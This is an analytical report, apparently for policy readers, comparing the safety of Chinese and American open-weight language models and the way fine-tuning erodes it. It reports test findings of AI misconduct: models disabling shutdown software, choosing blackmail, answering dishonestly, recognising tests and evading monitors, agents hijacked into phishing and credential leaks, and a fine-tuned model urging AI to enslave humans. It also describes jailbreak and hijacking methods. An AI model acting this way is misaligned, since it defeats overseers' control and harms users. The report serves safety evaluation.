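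Liability works poorly when victims can't tell which model or company caused the harm. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes responsibility hard to assign. Liability also works poorly for very large disasters. A start-up worth $5 million loses everything in a $5 million lawsuit or a $5 billion one, so liability gives it little reason to guard against the worse accident.

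### What deployers can't prevent

If safety is left to those who deploy the models, nobody makes a criminal's copy safer. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a Z.ai model from September 2026 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

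People who favour deployer responsibility can reply that banning American firms from using Qwen wouldn't solve this problem. Buytaert would let governments block a release if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but the Z.ai findings came later. Blocking a Chinese release also requires China's agreement. For this kind of harm, then, the West either needs Beijing's cooperation or has to rely on defences such as better cybersecurity.

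Testing can't remove deployers' dependence on Chinese models either. Sharma argues that adopters come to depend more on the next release, which they don't have yet, than on the weights already on their servers. Sharma thinks this dependence is still shallow but could deepen as engineers and tools specialise in Chinese models.

### What Alibaba and DeepSeek would still have to provide

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives developers, rather than deployers, primary responsibility for safeguards in open-weight models and treats commercial scanning tools as a supplement. Even if deployers took primary responsibility, they would need information that only the original developer has, such as what went into the training data and which failures its own tests found.

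Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and about three-quarters of them included some safety information. Much of it was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of what the developer had tested or where the model failed. Qwen's cards used fewer safety-related terms than Meta's or Google's. Counting terms is crude and doesn't measure Qwen's safety, but it suggests that Qwen's users get less information to work with. Popular models weren't better documented than unpopular ones, so demand alone hasn't fixed the problem.

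Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models whose outputs the developer used in training, how it aligned the new model and what the safety tests found. Deployers need the list of models because a distilled model can inherit traits from the model it was distilled from. Chinese companies accused of illicit distillation are unlikely to fill in that part honestly.

DeepSeek has promised some of this. Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, it will test models without external guardrails before releasing their weights, so the results will apply to the model that deployers download. It will also state in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. But the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so Airbnb may learn little from the tests about hijacked customer emails. DeepSeek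 also hasn't promised to publish its full safety analyses, and ChinaTechNews expects that some European organisations will still need to run their own tests.

Deployers would also want to know about flaws that developers discover after release. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready, then tells every site owner to upgrade. Alibaba could do the same for Qwen, but it has no list of the firms that downloaded the weights, so it would have to warn everyone publicly. Attackers would read the warning too and could exploit the flaw in any product whose owner was slow to replace the model.

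## How safe Chinese open-weight models are compared with American ones

Western firms benefit from helping Alibaba or DeepSeek only if those companies' models have flaws that matter, and replacing them with American ones makes the firms safer only if the American models have fewer flaws. Government institutes in Washington and London, research groups in Beijing and Shanghai, and a few independent auditors have tested Chinese models since 2025. Nearly all of their results are for the models as released, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

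The tests cover three kinds of property, which hurt different people when they fail.

| Property | Who suffers when it fails | How much of the West's stake comes from Western use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Victims of whoever misuses the model, anywhere | Very little, since anyone can download the weights |
| Resisting hijacking and writing sound code | The deployer and its customers | Nearly all of it |
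| Not deceiving, sabotaging or cheating | The deployer at first, possibly everyone later | Part of it, mostly through agents with real access |

These categories overlap a little. A firm whose public chatbot helps a customer plan a crime may end up in court, so it has some interest in the model refusing such requests.

### Agent hijacking

In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. In the hijacking test, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed the malicious instructions 12 times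 as often, on average, as agents built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' login details.

A ratio of 12 can mean very different levels of danger. If the American agents obeyed 1% of the attacks, DeepSeek's obeyed 12%, and a firm that switched to an American model would avoid 11 hijackings in every 100 attacks. If the American agents obeyed 5%, DeepSeek's obeyed 60%, and the firm would avoid 55. The benefit of switching depends on this difference in percentage points, which the announcement doesn't give.

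By July 2026 at least one Chinese developer had done much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private benchmark in which the model acts as an office assistant with access to invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid attacks with four different goals in each of these. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, they tried 31 public attacks on a practice set, picked the most effective, and measured how often it worked on fresh cases. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2.

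CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, as a determined attacker would. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed American models. This test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models. The perfect score on public attacks is also limited evidence of robustness, because a developer can find those attacks online and train against them. Z.ai has not reported its own hijacking results for the model.

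GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within a few points of each other on most of CAISI's tests of ability, so GLM's advantage probably doesn't come from being a smarter model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones weren't always harder to hijack. Robustness seems to take deliberate work, so Chinese developers probably can't count on getting it just by making their models more capable.

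Attacks that worked on the contest's more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. A firm with an easily hijacked model therefore has to worry about attacks written for better-defended models as well as those written for its own.

### Code quality and political answers

A coding agent can harm its deployer by writing bad code, even without an attacker. In CAISI's private PortBench test, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden checks test the result. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the checks and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8%, compared with 60.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of problems from real software projects, where the two Chinese models solved about 75% and the two American ones 81% to 87%.

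DeepSeek V4 Pro had already shown a similar pattern in April 2026, when CAISI (2026) tested its ability and cost but not its safeguards or resistance to hijacking. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro roughly matched two-month-old American models. On CAISI's own benchmarks, which the testers chose in advance and which included private tests, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. Buyers who rely on public scores will probably overestimate how well these models code.

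These tests measure skill, and a firm that picks a cheaper model can expect more mistakes and check for them. Insecure code is a bigger problem because it can work perfectly until someone attacks it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned matters that are politically sensitive in China. This could affect a human-rights group that uses DeepSeek to write code, for example, but most commercial prompts never mention such matters, and DeepSeek has since replaced R1. The finding also doesn't show that anyone intended the flaw, which could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects.

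The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CrowdStrike's result illustrates this, because a standard coding benchmark would not normally mention Chinese politics. Ordinary benchmarks miss hidden triggers in American models too.

Chinese models also give different answers about politics. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers on one dataset, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. This matters much more to a Western firm that builds a news or education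 product than to one that sorts support tickets.

### Refusing harmful requests

The largest gap that CAISI reported in September 2025 was in refusals. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did better here too, but unevenly. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The biology test measures how willing the model is to answer. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it can't show how much an attacker would learn.

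CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks to develop exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into an attack, and it refused none of them. The tasks stated no malicious purpose, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them, since security teams write exploits to find out which flaws are serious. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 sends cybersecurity queries to an older model and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections meant to block cyber work. Such restrictions can hamper defenders, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. But attackers have also fooled models by posing as defenders, so a permissive model helps both attackers and defenders.

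The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is the clearest evidence of what a permissive model can do. K3 was told to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so these figures overstate what K3 could do to a well-run company.

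The testers had switched off the American models' added filters to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whether the public versions would have refused. But the results show that a criminal would get more help from the best American model than from K3 if it didn't refuse. K3 is weaker, but anyone can download it, and no company can monitor people who run their own copy or close their accounts.

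Other Chinese models are similar. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter (*Import AI 454*) on an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 from April 2026. He writes that the evaluators found K2.5 about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on work with both peaceful and military uses, but that it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons. The evaluators came from several universities and research programmes, including one that Anthropic runs.

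Jailbreak scores vary so much between tests that no single test is a reliable guide. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents results that Concordia AI collected in 2025 on models from 15 developers. On a test using 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100, where higher scores are safer. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a one-person audit from August 2026, used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and a scale on which lower scores are safer. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.032) and Kimi K3 (0.048), scored as safer than GPT-4o (0.053) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.203).

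The Chinese models look much less safe when the attacker adapts. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that adaptive jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. DeepSeek commissioned the test but had no say over the findings.

CAISI's refusal results may understate the danger because they cover only misuse through prompts. Anyone who runs the weights can also modify the model to stop it refusing.

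### Filters on one side only

In its hijacking and refusal tests of July 2026, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their online services, with the extra filters that the public gets, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. CAISI says this matches how each kind of model would be deployed, since a firm that hosts GLM-5.2 itself gets only the weights.

The measured gap in safety therefore has two parts:

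$$G = (T_{US} - T_{CN}) + F$$

$T_{US}$ and $T_{CN}$ are the safety scores that the American and Chinese models would get from their training alone, and $F$ is the points that the American company's filters add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model scores 90 and a Chinese one 50. If the filters account for 30 of the 40 points between them, the American developer's training is only 10 points better.

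Filters can easily add that many points. Concordia AI found that guardrails raised DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biology. An American model that already refuses most requests has less room to improve, so its filters probably add fewer points than DeepSeek's did.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A firm choosing between Anthropic's online service and GLM-5.2 on its own servers should look at the whole safety gap, and CAISI's test suits that firm well. Someone deciding whether to help Z.ai with alignment should look at the part of the gap that comes from training, $T_{US} - T_{CN}$, because better training can't close the part that comes from filters. A firm that will install its own filter should also look mostly at the training part.

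Filters can also distort results in the other direction. Agarwal found that Moonshot's filter returned empty answers to 93% of one set of questions classed as benign in the audit, so a tester who counted those as refusals would have been measuring the filter, not K3. In the audit's tests of the weights without that filter, K3 wrongly refused only 4% of harmless requests and refused 86.5% of unsafe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26% on biology questions because a filter had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 65% on the rest.

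CAISI's American reference models also came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its 2025 monitoring, Concordia AI found that both companies had consistently low risk scores, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok rose sharply. If CAISI had compared DeepSeek with Grok, the gap between the countries might have looked much smaller.

For anyone who wants to replace Qwen, the relevant comparison is with open American models, but there is very little public evidence about their safety. CAISI included OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in its September 2025 tests, but NIST's announcement gives only combined figures for the American models on hijacking and jailbreaks. Concordia AI's 2025 monitoring found that open and closed models were broadly similar on safety, except in biology, where open models did notably worse. This suggests that openness itself explains little of the gap between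 Chinese and American models outside biology, but the comparison mixed models from different countries.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) covers a mix of models better suited to separating the effect of nationality from that of openness. The 13 models, tested in early 2026, included six open Chinese models, Google's open Gemma 3, and closed models from both countries. The main conclusions are about modern models in general. For example, newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier generations, which the researchers treat as a safety risk.

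CAISI works for a government that competes with China, which is a reason to check its choices carefully. In NIST's announcement, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published results that don't help Washington's argument. It reported that GLM-5.2 got a perfect score on public hijacking attacks. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after saying the year before that DeepSeek's models cost more. Chinese testers, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate, have also found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

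### Shutdown, blackmail and dishonesty

Several tests measure harmful behaviour that nobody requested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the results. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

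This is close to the 40% that Concordia AI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro without guardrails, though the tests and models differed. V4.1 Flash is also heavily used. Fangcun says it handled about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its release, more than any other model there.

The drop from 39% to 2% is good news for deployers because adding a sentence to the instructions is easy, but it only works for behaviour they have thought of. Liu and colleagues studied agents that pick up unsafe shortcuts from their own stored memories and from tools they build or reuse, and found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

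American models do similar things. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI model in a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Google DeepMind researchers found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts left out language stressing the importance of the goal, which businesses hardly ever include. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team replied that its prompts contained no such language. So artificial prompts can explain some of these results, but apparently not all.

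The strongest evidence of a difference between countries comes from the evaluation of Kimi K2.5. In an automated audit, it scored substantially higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on misaligned behaviour, flattering users and cooperating with misuse. Clark calls alignment the area of greatest divergence and sees "a very real east-west divide". He has an interest in that conclusion because his company, Anthropic, sells Claude, and the comparison again includes only two Western companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

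Agarwal's audit shows how much such results depend on the set-up. It put models in a fictional situation where they could blackmail someone, and separately tested whether they would answer honestly when they had an incentive not to. It ran Kimi K3 in two ways and compared it with three other models.

| Model and set-up | Resorted to blackmail | Honesty score (1 is best) | Said it was being tested |
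|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, reasoning and filter on | 4% | 0.94 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 on another host, reasoning off, no provider filter | 22% to 26% | 0.51 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 0.43 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 | 61% |

K3 looks almost as well behaved as Claude in one set-up and worse than GPT-4o in the other. The audit changed the reasoning setting and the filter at the same time, so it can't show which one mattered. A firm that downloads K3 and leaves reasoning on would get behavior somewhere between the two results, or perhaps outside that range. GPT-4o is an old model, released in 2024, so beating it is not much of an achievement.

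Test recognition, shown in the last column of the table, is a problem for every test of this kind. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and so look safer than it is. It may also treat the situation as a story and play the villain. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on Neo Research's measure of this awareness, the highest of any model the research group tested. Concordia AI and Fangcun both found that DeepSeek's models often recognised tests, and both warned readers to interpret the results with care.

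Recognising the test could therefore explain some of Claude's good result in the blackmail test, but probably not all of it. If the 61% applies to those 100 runs, Claude showed no sign of recognising the test in about 39 of them, and it chose blackmail in none. By the same calculation a deployer would use for hijacking tests, zero failures in 39 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, still far below DeepSeek's 98%. However, Claude may have recognised the test in more runs than it admitted, which this calculation doesn't account for.

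A Chinese-led team has made the most systematic attempt to measure the risk of loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave ten Chinese models and three American ones 29 kinds of task and combined the results into a single score:

$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

$M$ measures misaligned motives, such as seeking power or protecting itself. $C$ measures dangerous abilities, including hacking and acting without supervision. $E$ measures how well the model evades monitoring. The researchers multiply the three because a model needs all of them to escape control, so one with only misaligned motives or only dangerous abilities is not much of a threat.

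The researchers checked the score on 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal while GPT-4.1 monitored it. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful goal and the monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.84. This is promising, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. At the level of individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

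The results don't divide neatly by country. The researchers contrast GPT-5.2, which had low failure rates, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is about as capable as GPT-5.2, was more prone to loss of control, a difference they attribute mainly to how well each model evades monitoring. Qwen models also showed more misaligned motives when reasoning was switched on. Many deployers want reasoning on because it makes the models more capable.

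Under this formula, a less capable model can get a lower score than an equally badly aligned one. Suppose an American and a Chinese model both score 0.5 on motives and 0.5 on evasion, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the American one scores 0.8 on dangerous abilities and the Chinese one 0.4. The American model's overall score is 0.2 and the Chinese one's is 0.1. If the Chinese model catches up in ability, its score doubles even if its alignment stays the same. A low score for a Chinese model today may therefore partly reflect its weaker abilities.

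### How big the gap is, and which models it leaves out

GPT and Claude seem clearly safer than the Chinese open-weight models. The gap is large for biology refusals and misaligned behaviour, though filters account for an unknown part of the gap in biology refusals. There is no good evidence of a similar gap between Chinese models and other American ones. Gemini and Grok have done badly on some of the same measures, and few public comparisons include the open models from OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia that are supposed to replace Qwen.

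The gap is narrowing in places. GLM-5.2 is the best example, with better resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks than earlier Chinese models. Concordia AI also found that the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version, and Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools. Agarwal's 98% figure for blackmail predates the August version, so it probably no longer describes DeepSeek's current models. But the improvement is uneven. Kimi K3, released in July, a month after GLM-5.2, had safeguards that did not prevent offensive hacking.

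The most important omission is Qwen, the model family that developers download and modify most. None of CAISI's assessments of individual Chinese models is about a Qwen model. Huang and colleagues tested five Qwen models, but only for loss of control, and the smallest had 14 billion parameters. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested had 27 billion. Most downloads are of small models, so most copies in circulation are of models smaller than any in these studies. Many of these can do little damage, but people also build small models into agents, and a small model may be easier to hijack.

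Code security has been studied far less than hijacking, and CrowdStrike's work on R1 is already old. Researchers also know little about how Chinese models behave over days of work inside a real company, where there would be fewer obvious signs of a test.

CAISI could fill the most useful of these gaps fairly easily. It seems to have published no assessment of a Chinese model since its July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, so its public results don't cover newer releases such as DeepSeek V4.1, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8. It already has a private hijacking benchmark, and anyone can download Qwen, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Muse Glimmer. If CAISI ran all of these models on the benchmark without added filters, the results would show a firm like Airbnb how much safety it would gain by switching to an American open model.

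## Which safety properties survive when a model is modified

Most published safety scores for Chinese models are for the versions their developers released, but Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen. Helping Alibaba align Qwen does little for Airbnb's guests if customising the model removes that alignment, but if most of it remains, Airbnb benefits without doing anything. How much remains depends on the safety property. Training on a hundred harmless examples can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse, while some hidden behaviours have survived training designed to remove them.

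### What fine-tuning changes

During fine-tuning, a program gives the model an example, measures how unlikely the model found the desired answer, and nudges the weights to make that answer more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error on the example and $\eta$ for the step size. This rule does not protect behaviour that the examples leave out. Customer-service conversations, for instance, contain no requests for malware, so training on them does not test whether the model still refuses such requests.

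Many firms train an adapter instead of changing the downloaded weights. The commonest kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is a frozen block of the developer's weights, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The firm trains only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can take. A rank-8 adapter for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full block. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found that about 96% of the adapters it catalogued on Hugging Face used LoRA.

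A model learns knowledge and refusals at different stages of training. In pre-training, the long first stage, it learns from an enormous quantity of text, and it uses what it learns there in almost everything it writes. Refusal training comes near the end and uses far fewer examples. It teaches the model to decline when it recognises a harmful request, but it doesn't remove what the model knows about weapons or malware.

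Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe this as a routing problem, and tested the idea by looking inside models before and after fine-tuning. They measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights, using a matrix called the empirical Fisher information:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^\top$$

Each $g_i$ measures how the probability of refusing harmful request $i$ responds to a tiny change in each weight. A small change $\delta$ shifts the model's answers by roughly $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top \hat F\,\delta$, so the largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$ determines how much damage a change in the worst direction can do. In one part of the model's last layer, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised that eigenvalue 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for a set of science questions.

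Fine-tuning changed how the model responded to harmful requests but seemed to leave its ability to recognise them largely intact. When Guo and colleagues decoded the fine-tuned model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew through the network, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Swapping internal states between the two models showed that the final layer had the most influence on which signal prevailed.

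### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues found the same in newer experiments, where models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Random examples did about as much damage as examples the researchers had picked for conflicting with the safety training, which is evidence against the popular explanation that a few unusual, conflicting examples cause the problem. A firm therefore can't protect itself just by cleaning its data.

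Taraghi and colleagues found much less damage using the same set of harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four methods that leave the original weights frozen, and analysed 235 of the resulting models. The average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Only Gemma got significantly worse. Qwen improved slightly, though it started at 84 and had more room to improve than Llama, which started at 94.

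The two studies can both be right. Taraghi and colleagues never changed the original weights directly, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early collapse in safety, although the protection weakened with more data. The aligned models that Guo and colleagues examined most closely had probably also received less safety training than a commercial model gets. Taraghi and colleagues used cleaned conversation data, which may have reinforced good behaviour, but their models still became less safe on some kinds of request, including fraud and privacy violations, which the average did not show. The set-up that Taraghi and colleagues used is closer to what a typical firm does, while the collapse that Guo and colleagues measured shows how much safety a model can lose even when the training data is harmless.

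In *Safety Direction Adapter*, two researchers at a Japanese government institute tested derivatives that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows how many points the derivatives lost on average compared with the original developer's finished model. A negative number means that they improved.

| What the benchmarks measure | Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B | Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B |
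|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The Llama figures make ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it is, because one of the eight "derivatives" is Meta's own base model, from before it was trained to act as an assistant. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests is about 3 points. On average, the Qwen derivatives kept refusing harmful requests but began refusing many harmless ones too, which a firm's customers would notice quickly. That average covers only four models, and they varied widely. A coding model called Sushi-Coder lost 13 points on harmful requests, while another derivative gained 18.

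The audit also measured how far each derivative had drifted from the original in the internal direction that governs refusal. The drift varied widely and predicted the loss of safety poorly, so a firm can't replace behavioural tests with an inspection of the weights. It also can't rely on another firm's test of a similar model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and finds that harmfulness scores changed even when only the random seed differed.

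Lost refusals are fairly easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought them back with a few safety examples, and could halve the rate of harmful answers by making the model begin with a fixed refusal-style phrase. The patch in *Safety Direction Adapter* restored more than the Llama derivatives had lost. These repairs work because the original developer had already taught the model to recognise harmful requests. Better alignment at Alibaba could therefore help Airbnb even when fine-tuning damages that alignment, because Airbnb's engineers would have more to recover.

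Resistance to agent hijacking matters more to Airbnb than refusals do, but nobody seems to have measured properly whether it survives fine-tuning. The audit includes a test of hidden or conflicting instructions, but its safety score averages that test with four tests of harmful requests, so a derivative could become much easier to hijack while its score barely changed.

### Narrow training that spreads

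Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to its training data. Jan Betley and colleagues, who first reported this in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), Nature Asia's summary of the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

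The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which reports a much larger replication. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

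Only two of the 12 models became clearly more misaligned in both runs of the experiment, and both were Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Size seems to explain this better than country of origin, because the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. Small Qwen models, which make up most downloads, are therefore at less risk than the large Chinese models that firms use as coding agents.

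The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs in which it occurred, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill being learned. The other two runs kept 75% and 87%. A firm can do this cheaply by saving copies during training and testing each one. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the copy of Qwen3-235B that they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one.

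Ordinary tests can also miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model seemed aligned in standard tests, whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) concerned coding, the model gave misaligned answers, and it gave more of them the more insecure code it had been trained on. A firm that tested its new coding agent only with general questions would probably miss the misalignment.

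A firm that fine-tunes a model on an archive containing some bad code won't necessarily make the model malicious. Betley's team saw no such effect from secure code, or from the same insecure code when the prompts said it was for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the effects of training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code with and without the teaching explanation. Although the code was identical, the two datasets changed the model's weights in different and often opposing directions, which suggests that the model was learning something about intent as well as about code.

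Giordani also compared the insecure-code model with Qwen as it was before Alibaba aligned it. Both assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer that the aligned version strongly suppressed. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning eroded alignment and exposed older tendencies rather than creating new ones. If that is right, emergent misalignment is closely related to the loss of refusals. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, even after accounting for size. Those models may simply have had more alignment to lose, but the finding still means that a better-aligned Qwen would not necessarily be more robust.

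### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A derivative can also pick up traits from training data that another model wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a form of this that they called subliminal learning. They prompted GPT-4.1 (the teacher) to love owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 (the student) on those numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

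A simple calculation shows why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs on any data at all, its own change is approximately

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

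$J$ describes how the outputs on that data respond to each weight. The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall and usually moves towards it, even if the data are only numbers. The formula doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait, since the movement may mostly affect other traits. When the two models start from different weights, $\Delta_T$ isn't a useful direction for the student, which fits the finding that the effect mainly occurs between copies of the same model.

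Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy doubts the explanation and suspects that meaningful references to the trait stayed in the data. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which ones carry a trait.

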